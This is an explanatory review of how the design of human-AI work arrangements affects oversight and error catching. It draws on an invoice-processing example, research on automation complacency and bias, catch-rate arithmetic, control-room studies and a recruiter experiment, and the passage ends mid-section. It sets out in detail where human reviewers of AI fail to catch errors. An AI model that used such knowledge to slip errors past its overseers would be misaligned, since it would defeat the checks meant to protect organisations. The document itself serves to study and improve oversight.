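# How the design of human-AI teams at work affects oversight and error catching

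## Replacement, augmentation and how error catching is measured

Human oversight of AI at work means having people check an AI system's output and correct it when it is wrong. Companies, hospitals and public bodies rely on it as a safeguard, and some laws require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. The safeguard often fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, notes that overseers can miss wrong outputs, intervene badly or introduce errors of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only where the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes.

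Oversight and error catching depend heavily on how an organisation divides work between people and AI. In a replacement-style design, the AI does the task and people monitor it, approve its results or handle exceptions. In an augmentation-style design, a person still does the task and the AI advises, drafts parts of it or checks it. In both designs, the reviewer is the person whose job includes noticing and correcting the AI's errors, whatever their job title.

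Here, "replacement" and "augmentation" describe only who does the work, so a design that counts as augmentation can make a person's decisions better or worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "augmentation" only when AI assistance improves a person's decisions, and "impairment" when it makes them worse.

### One invoice in five arrangements

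Accounts departments illustrate the range of designs well because the task is familiar and errors cost money. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an AI agent's failures to their causes, works through a consultancy's invoice for $45,000. The agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, read the figures correctly but applied an outdated rule. Its written procedures sent invoices under $50,000 down a standard route, and nobody had updated them when company policy changed to have the procurement department review anything above $25,000. The agent looked up the supplier and found a flag requiring procurement review, but ignored it because the procedures gave no instruction to check it. It then matched the amount to the purchase order and treated the match as sufficient, although the order listed procurement's approval as pending.

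If the AI works alone, the payment goes out, and the company learns of the mistake from an auditor or a dispute, if at all.

If human approval is added, the AI prepares the payment and a clerk signs it off. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, outlines such an agent. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, flags mismatches and drafts an approval proposal. It cannot release payments above a set amount by itself, and finance staff stay accountable for what they pay. The clerk could stop the $45,000 payment, but would have to open the supplier's record or remember the new policy, because the proposal itself shows an amount that matches.

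Organisations adopt this arrangement largely to save time. In the invoice pipeline of *MADP* (2026), staff spend about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. The screen shows the document beside the data that the AI extracted from it. When a document meets preset thresholds for confidence and consistency, the clerk can confirm it without inspecting the details. The automatic checks behind this are sensible, requiring that subtotal plus tax equal the total and that the invoice date precede the due date, but the consultancy's invoice could pass all of them.

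A routing rule sends each item to the AI, to a person or to both. In a common version, the AI completes the items where its confidence score is high and a clerk handles the rest, so the clerk no longer sees the easy cases. How well this works depends on how well the score separates correct readings from wrong ones. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested this with two AI models on invoices and advertising order forms from three public collections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the models' own confidence signals scored between 0.54 and 0.74. Asking a model the same question five times and counting the agreement did not help much, because a model that systematically misreads a field gives the same wrong value each time.

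The OCBC team then built a separate score from other evidence, such as the legibility of the text, the usual position of that field on similar documents, and the agreement of a second model. This score reached 0.90 or more. It let the system approve 49 to 72% of fields without review while keeping the error rate among those fields at or below a target of 10%. That target is loose for payments, and Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical error. Out of 1,000 fields, roughly 490 to 720 would skip review, and as many as 49 to 72 of those could be wrong. A 5% target cuts the share that skips review to between 28 and 68%. The score is also weakest on documents with an unfamiliar layout, though the system is built to send those to a person. The score would not stop the consultancy's invoice if it came in a familiar, legible format, because it measures whether the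 AI read the page correctly, not whether the payment rule is current.

In an augmentation design, the AI advises and a person decides. The clerk works through the invoice and the AI recommends paying it. Amin and colleagues show mathematically why adding the AI's judgement to the clerk's may not improve the decision. The value of what the person knows, v(H), is the reduction in expected loss if the person uses that knowledge perfectly, and v(A,H) is the value of the person's and the AI's information together. The AI's advice is then worth at most v(A,H) − v(H), the value of the information the person did not already have. Using the advice badly carries a penalty, which is subtracted from this gain. If the penalty is larger than the gain, the advice does harm.

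The penalty comes from double counting. The clerk and the AI have both looked at the same purchase order, and the clerk takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. How much this matters depends on how far their knowledge overlaps. With little overlap, the person gains even from a weak AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and the organisation should withhold its advice until it is good enough. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best option. The person alone does better while the AI is weak, and the AI alone does better once it is strong. These results concern average losses, so they bear on how many errors get out, but an arrangement can do best on that measure even if nobody catches any of the AI's errors.

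In the fifth arrangement, the clerk decides first, and the AI then compares the decision with the records and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The AI can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a mistake. An AI checker with the outdated procedures would raise no alarm over the $45,000, but the clerk has to open the supplier's record to do the job and may have seen the flag there.

Workplaces mix these arrangements. The agent in *The Integrator Advantage* needs a signature only above a certain amount and can act alone below it. The way people work with an AI can also drift from the official design. A clerk who receives advice on every invoice and accepts it within seconds is in practice approving the AI's work.

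### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists faced this problem of mixed designs in cockpits and control rooms long before current AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The level of automation at each stage is the extent to which a machine takes it over. Because this level can differ between stages, a system doesn't have to be classed as either "manual" or "automatic".

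For the invoice, gathering means extracting the amount and supplier and fetching the purchase order. Analysing means comparing them and judging whether they match. Deciding means choosing to pay, hold or query, and acting means releasing the money. Levels are easiest to see at the deciding stage. At a low level, the software lists the options and the clerk picks one. At a higher level, it chooses an option and carries it out unless the clerk vetoes it. At the highest level, it chooses and pays without human input.

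This description shows differences between arrangements that sound alike. "AI with human approval" may mean that a payment goes out only if the clerk agrees, or that it goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk objects. If the clerk is distracted, the first rule delays a payment and the second lets a wrong one through. Likewise, an AI that only extracts and compares data leaves the decision to the clerk, while one that recommends payment has a role in the deciding stage, even though a person still releases the payment.

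Researchers summarise a system's levels of automation across all stages as its degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages or works at a higher level within a stage. The scale ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, a system that fully automates data gathering has no clear rank against one that gathers little data but makes a tentative recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues also insisted that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A clerk who no longer enters data must instead monitor the machine that does, which takes a different skill.

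### Complacency and automation bias

Two terms describe how that watching goes wrong. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has been reliable and other work competes for attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on it and linked complacency to heavy workloads in which manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. A clerk who has approved 2,000 correct proposals and has suppliers waiting on the phone works under these conditions. Checking a system less often because it rarely fails is partly sensible, so the clerk becomes complacent only when they check less than the remaining errors and their consequences would justify.

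Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search and judgement. It can lead to what researchers call errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, an AI recommends paying a $45,000 invoice, and the clerk pays it although the supplier's record, open on the same screen, requires a procurement review. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the aid did not flag. A clerk might check the twelve invoices that the AI marked as suspicious but never open a thirteenth that needed review. An AI's advice can leave people worse off when it is wrong, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found among raters who checked facts with an AI's help.

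A warning such as "check the AI's recommendation carefully" addresses wrong advice but does little about omissions, because the clerk has no recommendation to check on an invoice they never open.

### Catch rate and wrongful override

The accuracy of the final decisions can mislead when comparing arrangements, though it is the most natural measure. It helps to also measure the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and wrongful overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one.

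Suppose an AI processes 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Reviewer A corrects 60 of the errors but introduces errors into 40 of the 900 correct answers, leaving 100 − 60 + 40 = 80 errors. Reviewer B corrects 30 and introduces 10, leaving 100 − 30 + 10 = 80. Both finish at 92% accuracy, but reviewer A's catch rate is 60% and reviewer B's is 30%.

Their remaining errors differ too. Reviewer A lets through 40 of the AI's mistakes and adds 40 new ones, while reviewer B lets through 70 and adds 10. If a wrongly paid invoice costs more than a wrongly blocked one, and the AI's errors are mostly wrong payments, the company should prefer A.

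A team can have a low catch rate and still make few final errors because the AI makes few errors to begin with. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a clerk who approves everything unread catches no errors but still scores 90%. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same clerk scores 99%, so final accuracy in such a workplace mostly measures the AI's accuracy.

This holds until the AI changes. If an AI gets E items wrong and R items right, the number of errors left after review is E × (1 − catch rate) + R × (wrongful override rate). The table applies the two reviewers' rates to the same 1,000 items with a better and a worse AI.

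| Items the AI gets wrong | Final errors, no reviewer | Final errors, reviewer A | Final errors, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 | 300 | 151 | 218 |

The reviewers tie only when the AI makes 100 errors. If a policy change or a new type of invoice raises the AI's errors to 300, reviewer A prevents far more damage than the other reviewer. If the AI makes only 20 errors, both reviewers do more harm than good, and A does more harm than the other. An organisation that looked only at final accuracy in a good year might therefore remove reviewer A, or train A to intervene less, and learn that this was a mistake only when the AI failed in a new way.

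The table assumes that the catch rates stay fixed, which favors the reviewers. A catch rate is an average over the errors that occurred. If all 30 of reviewer B's catches were amounts that did not add up, B's catch rate for outdated rules might be zero, and the old figure would not show this.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, to the detection of bad outputs. The reviewer gathers cues that an output may be wrong and intervenes once the evidence passes some threshold. The catch rate therefore depends on both how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily the reviewer intervenes. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart, d′, is the distance between the catch rate and the wrongful override rate after both are converted to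 positions on a normal curve. It is about 1.95 for reviewer A and 1.76 for reviewer B. A is slightly better at telling wrong outputs from right ones and much more willing to intervene. If B lowered the threshold enough to catch 60 errors, B would wrongly override about 59 correct answers, compared with A's 40. Most of the gap in catch rate thus comes from willingness to intervene, which instructions and incentives might change faster than training would.

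Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance, which is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. They left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because a person who agrees with a mostly correct AI may be judging well or not judging at all. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise, so it is uncertain how far their figures apply to an experienced accounts clerk.

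A catch rate is hard to measure at work because the count of the AI's errors must include those nobody noticed. Experimenters plant errors or use items with known answers, but a company has to recheck a random sample of finished work, including items that the AI approved by itself. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample must be. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, the company must recheck about 10,000 items to find 100 errors. Even then, an observed catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

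### What a reviewer needs to correct an error

A reviewer can fail at several points, so success depends on several kinds of conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues build on that work and separate what monitoring requires from what intervention requires. Their conditions can be summarized as attention, information, skill, time, motive and authority.

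To catch an error, the clerk first has to be paying attention to the invoice when it matters. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, and a screen that presents every item as equally fine gives them nothing to focus on. The clerk also needs access to information that reveals the error. A clerk who sees only the AI's summary and a matching amount can't tell that procurement approval is still pending, however careful they are.

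People need skill to judge the evidence they have about an AI system's output. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports on research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 firms using AI accounting software. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its outputs even when the software had marked them as uncertain. Both groups had the warning, so information alone does not explain the difference. Skill also has to be maintained. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who only monitor a system lose the practice they need to take over from it.

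Management largely controls the clerk's time and motive to catch errors. Forty-five seconds may be enough to compare an amount with a purchase order but not to look up a policy. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance raise the clerk's threshold for disagreeing with the AI, as does a manager who asks for reasons only when the clerk disagrees. Shared responsibility can also weaken motive. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers and identified a risk that it would become unclear which of them was responsible.

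Authority is the power to act on the judgement by holding the payment, changing the record or stopping the system. It has to cover more than the single item. A clerk who blocks the $45,000 payment has caught one error, but the agent will repeat it on later invoices over $25,000 until someone with access to the written procedures corrects the threshold.

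## Operators who monitor automated plants and aircraft

Power stations, chemical plants and airlines automated much of their routine control decades before offices had AI. They kept operators to watch the machines and step in when something went wrong, so they provide the longest record of how replacement-style designs work. The subject became urgent after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because investigators found that operators' errors had contributed to it. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems.

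### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating operators' tasks makes the remaining human work harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates every task that can be specified, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody planned as a job. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge's central claim is that automation takes away what people need to monitor and intervene.

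Operators need manual skill to take over from automation. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has usually already gone wrong.

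Operators need to understand how a process behaves to diagnose its faults. They build this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. Researchers have since measured this kind of skill loss in medicine.

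An operator who takes over from an automatic controller also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without this preparation and with very little information.

Monitoring is harder than it seems. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to log readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

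Operators face a further problem if the company automated the task because a computer does it better. They cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen when it weighs more factors than a person can, more quickly and by more exact criteria. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task" because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had found inadequate.

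Her remedies depend on how fast the system can fail. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. If the process can be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. When the time available falls between these two, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time. Operators could maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift or by practising in a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

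Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

Bainbridge built this argument from observations and other people's studies, and did not test it as a whole. Some early experiments support it. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch describes, found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. But keeping the person in charge does not always improve performance. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the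 computer.

### Complacency when other tasks compete

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. In a simplified flight simulator, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any faults the system missed. For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for others it alternated between these two rates.

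After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When participants only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently and the difference disappeared. The system's errors were the faults it missed, so the experiment measured roughly what share of its errors people caught. Boredom alone cannot explain the results, since people did best when monitoring was their only task.

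This fits the explanation in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review that manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. People have a reason to keep checking a machine if its performance varies. Checking may not be enough, though, because people can look directly at a reading that contradicts the automation and fail to take it in.

These experiments probably make monitoring look easier than it is at work. People who monitor a system that misses one fault in eight often see it fail, but many workplace systems fail far less often. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so an average over many failures can hide poor performance on the first. In an office where the AI makes one serious error a month, the reviewer may get little chance to improve.

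### Losing track of the situation

Even an operator who notices a failure may be slow to deal with it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and link it to a loss of situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions, and varied how much control it had. When the system failed and the students had to decide for themselves, those with lower awareness of the situation took longer. Students who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can see the same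 information as someone choosing it themselves, but doesn't have to work out what it means.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a changing control task in which computers took over different parts of the work. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out decisions. When it failed, people who had no longer been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. But people had a lower workload and higher awareness when a computer chose among the options. Automation can free people's attention as well as make them less involved, and its effect on awareness depends on how they use the freed attention.

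### Wrong advice and missing alerts in flight simulators

Noticing that a running system is wrong is a different problem from taking over one that has stopped. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the first problem in 1999. Students flew a simple flight simulation. Some had only instruments, while others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the instruments were always accurate.

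On events the aid failed to announce, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without it. The unaided group's result shows that the events were easy to detect, so having the aid made people miss things they would otherwise have seen. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

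Professional experience did not protect pilots from the same kinds of errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not report. When the automation falsely reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down despite other indications that it was running normally. The study was small and had no group without automation, so it cannot show how much the automation worsened their performance.

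In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong advice. Mosier and colleagues later found no clear advantage for crews of professional pilots either. Two people who watch the same screen and rely on the same aid tend to make the same mistake, so their checks are far from independent. If the checks were independent and each person missed 41% of the unannounced events, as the students did, both would miss only about 17% (0.41 × 0.41).

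The 2000 study also found that teaching participants about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events when the automation announced nothing and so gave them no recommendation to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts become complacent, that simple practice does not fix this, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Letting people experience failures may do more than warning them. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The experience reduced their complacency but did not eliminate it. An accounts department could do something similar by putting known errors into practice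 invoices.

### The degree of automation and the cost of failure

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to see what happens as the degree rises. They expected more automation to help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

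The experiments measured different things, from tracking error to the time to find a fault, and many did not report the size of their effects. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by performance, giving tied ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. A value of +1 means performance rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

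| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit during normal operation. The results for workload and awareness are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and individual studies disagree. None of the figures measures the size of a loss. A correlation of −0.34 shows only a moderately consistent tendency for recovery to get worse.

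Onnasch and colleagues placed the critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, a higher degree of automation correlated with better normal performance (+0.68) and worse recovery when the automation failed (−0.90). They suggest that choosing an action keeps people engaged with the situation. If recovery is a serious concern, they advise leaving people at least some part in deciding and acting. They found no intermediate degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

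The boundary is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments contributed results on recovery, and both came from the laboratory of Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis.

The recovery measure also differs from the catch rate, because it describes how well people perform a task by hand after the automation has stopped completely. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice, or missing what the automation failed to report, as signs of poor situation awareness. The situation awareness result, which is weaker and more mixed, is therefore the evidence most relevant to catching an AI's errors.

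### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic nuclear simulators, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, more automation improved normal performance once, worsened it once and made no significant difference twice. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no significant effect.

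*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation, re-examined four earlier nuclear simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records and identified 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop, but after expert analysis they did not find the expected decline in performance. In another study, automated procedures made normal work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Its weaknesses were that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators and that nobody had to use the automated procedures.

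*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their main test, in which eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator with a computerised procedure system set to four degrees of automation. While the crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. They had to close a second valve to block the leak, and later disturbances made the same fault matter again. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, and the crews' handling of the fault did not change significantly.

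Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections:

- The failure was in the valve, while the procedure system whose automation varied kept working as designed.
- The awareness test asked crews which plant readings were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
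- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They answered the objection about sample size by adding two more test scenarios from the same series of experiments. The effects of automation on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). This result makes a large effect on handling the valve fault unlikely, but it does not answer the objection about what failed.

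That objection matters most for error catching. When a procedure system stops because a valve is stuck, the crew can see that something is wrong. If it had directed them to the wrong valve, they would have had to doubt the system to catch the error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether nuclear crews notice wrong advice. The meta-analysis has a similar gap, since its recovery results come from complete breakdowns.

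Later work has not settled the question. Tao and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With more automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their awareness fell. This supports the lumberjack prediction on awareness, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning had found the reverse in the same industry. Differences in how the studies measured awareness could explain some of the conflict.

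In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Many experiments switch the automation off or make it wrong for no apparent reason. In real incidents, a faulty sensor may feed bad data to a system that then works as designed. None of the fifteen commentaries that followed defended the usual experimental failures as representative of real work, but the two sides still disagreed about the lumberjack effect. Its defenders pointed to aviation accidents in which experienced crews had lost track of the situation. However, accident records omit the flights on which crews caught the problem, so they cannot show how often automation makes people miss one.

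*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an air traffic control experiment in which participants had one aid that highlighted possible conflicts between aircraft and another that was more highly automated. The highlighting could help people when the more automated aid failed, as long as the highlighting stayed reliable. When both aids failed, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. Leaving the final decision to a person may therefore not help much if the software has already directed their attention away from the problem.

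### What carries over to office work with AI

Unlike operators of plants and aircraft, most office workers do not need to react within seconds or have the manual skills of continuous control. An invoice does not change while a clerk reads it, so the clerk can hold the payment, open the supplier's record and rebuild their knowledge of the situation, which Bainbridge's operator had no time to do. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Office reviewers have this advantage only if their employer gives them enough time.

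Results on recovery after a breakdown are also a poor guide to most office errors. If an accounting AI stops working, everyone notices and payments are late. A wrong output that looks normal is more dangerous, and the experiments on complacency and wrong advice are more relevant to it. They depend on a system that is usually right and, for complacency, on other work that competes for attention. Both conditions can occur outside cockpits, and an employer's incentives can increase or reduce the attention that the other work draws.

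In some respects, office reviewers have a harder task than pilots. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate instruments beside the faulty aid, whereas a clerk may see only the AI's own summary. A clerk who approves a wrong payment may also not hear about it for months, while an operator who adjusts a process can see the result within minutes. If people learn to recognise faults by using their knowledge and seeing the results, as Bainbridge argued, this slow feedback gives the clerk few chances to improve.

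Her point about supervising a superior machine applies to some office tasks more than others. A clerk can check an AI's addition or look up the rule it cites, even if the AI works much faster. But a forecast or a judgement about a supplier's reliability may contain nothing so definite to check, so the clerk can only consider whether it seems reasonable.

The distinction between analysing and choosing also applies to office work. Where missed errors are costly, the meta-analysis gives some reason to prefer an AI that only marks mismatches in invoices over one that recommends payment. The air traffic experiment suggests having clerks regularly examine invoices that the AI did not mark.

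Current AI also covers more of the work than the systems in these experiments did. catlab (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that generative AI can automate all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying an action. Its users are often untrained and apply it to any subject, whereas researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in limited domains. It is still unknown whether the effect stays the same, grows or changes form under these conditions. An accounts clerk falls between the two groups, trained in accounts but perhaps not in how the AI fails.

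## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI advice

People in the aircraft and control-room experiments checked a machine less when it worked consistently well. If office workers do the same, an organisation's reviewers will become less careful when it buys a more accurate AI, and its decisions could even become worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this on professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The recruiters used an AI's advice to choose whom to interview, which is an augmentation-style design.

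### Four groups of recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform. All had at least a year's experience, and they charged about $40 an hour on average. Each agreed to spend an hour screening 44 applications for a software engineering job and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Studies of hiring rarely have a correct answer to compare decisions with. To create one, Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, and told the recruiters to consider only mathematical ability. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose to interview someone above a set level of ability or rejected someone below it. Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision from one to five. Dell'Acqua combined the decision and the rating into a ten-point accuracy score, which ranged from wrong with extreme confidence to correct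 with extreme confidence.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI, and another received "perfect" predictions, which were the correct answers. The other two used real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, one about 85% accurate and the other about 75%. Every recruiter with an AI knew its accuracy from the instructions.

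The recruiters screened four applications alone and then eight with their AI, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the next 32 applications, which they screened without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

### Accuracy, time and experience

For the groups with AI, the accuracy, time and click figures below are the average without AI plus the difference that Dell'Acqua estimated after adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics.

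| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Ten-point accuracy score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher than those with the stronger one on both accuracy measures. The difference was borderline significant on the ten-point measure (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for experience and initial accuracy). On right-or-wrong decisions, it was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that the weaker AI worked better therefore depends heavily on how confident the recruiters felt. Recruiters with either AI scored higher on average than those without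 one, but only the gain from the weaker AI was statistically significant.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI took about 50% longer on each application than those without AI. Recruiters with the stronger AI took about as long as those without AI, so they were "asleep" only compared with the weaker-AI group. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual. The click data show that they did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they may have used the extra time to weigh the same information against the AI's advice.

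About 72% of the recruiters said they had considerable experience in recruitment. The weaker AI raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. With perfect predictions, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters relying more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is often wrong but leads to mistakes when it is always right. Apart from the gains from perfect predictions, these estimates are too imprecise to show much by themselves.

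### How many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught

Dell'Acqua does not report a catch rate, but the published figures imply one. Of 100 applications, the stronger AI got about 15 wrong. Recruiters using it disagreed with it on about 26 and made about 26 wrong decisions, so they must have corrected about 8 of the AI's errors and overturned about 18 of its correct recommendations. Their catch rate was therefore about 52%, and their wrongful override rate about 22%.

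The weaker AI got about 25 applications wrong. Recruiters who used it disagreed with it on about 47 applications and made about 25 wrong decisions. This implies that they corrected nearly 24 of its errors (about 95%) and overturned about 23 of its correct recommendations (about 31%).

A catch rate of 95% is suspiciously high, because recruiters who were as accurate as the group without AI and judged independently of the AI would have caught about 72% of its errors. The weaker AI may have made mistakes that were easy to see, or the rounded accuracy figures may distort the calculation. The gap between the two groups is so large that it would probably remain after correcting for such problems. The two groups ended up with almost the same number of errors but differed greatly in how many of the AI's errors they caught, like the two reviewers with equal final accuracy in the invoice example.

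### When effort is worth making

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a mathematical model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI's signal or put effort into examining the application properly. The recruiter makes the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt.

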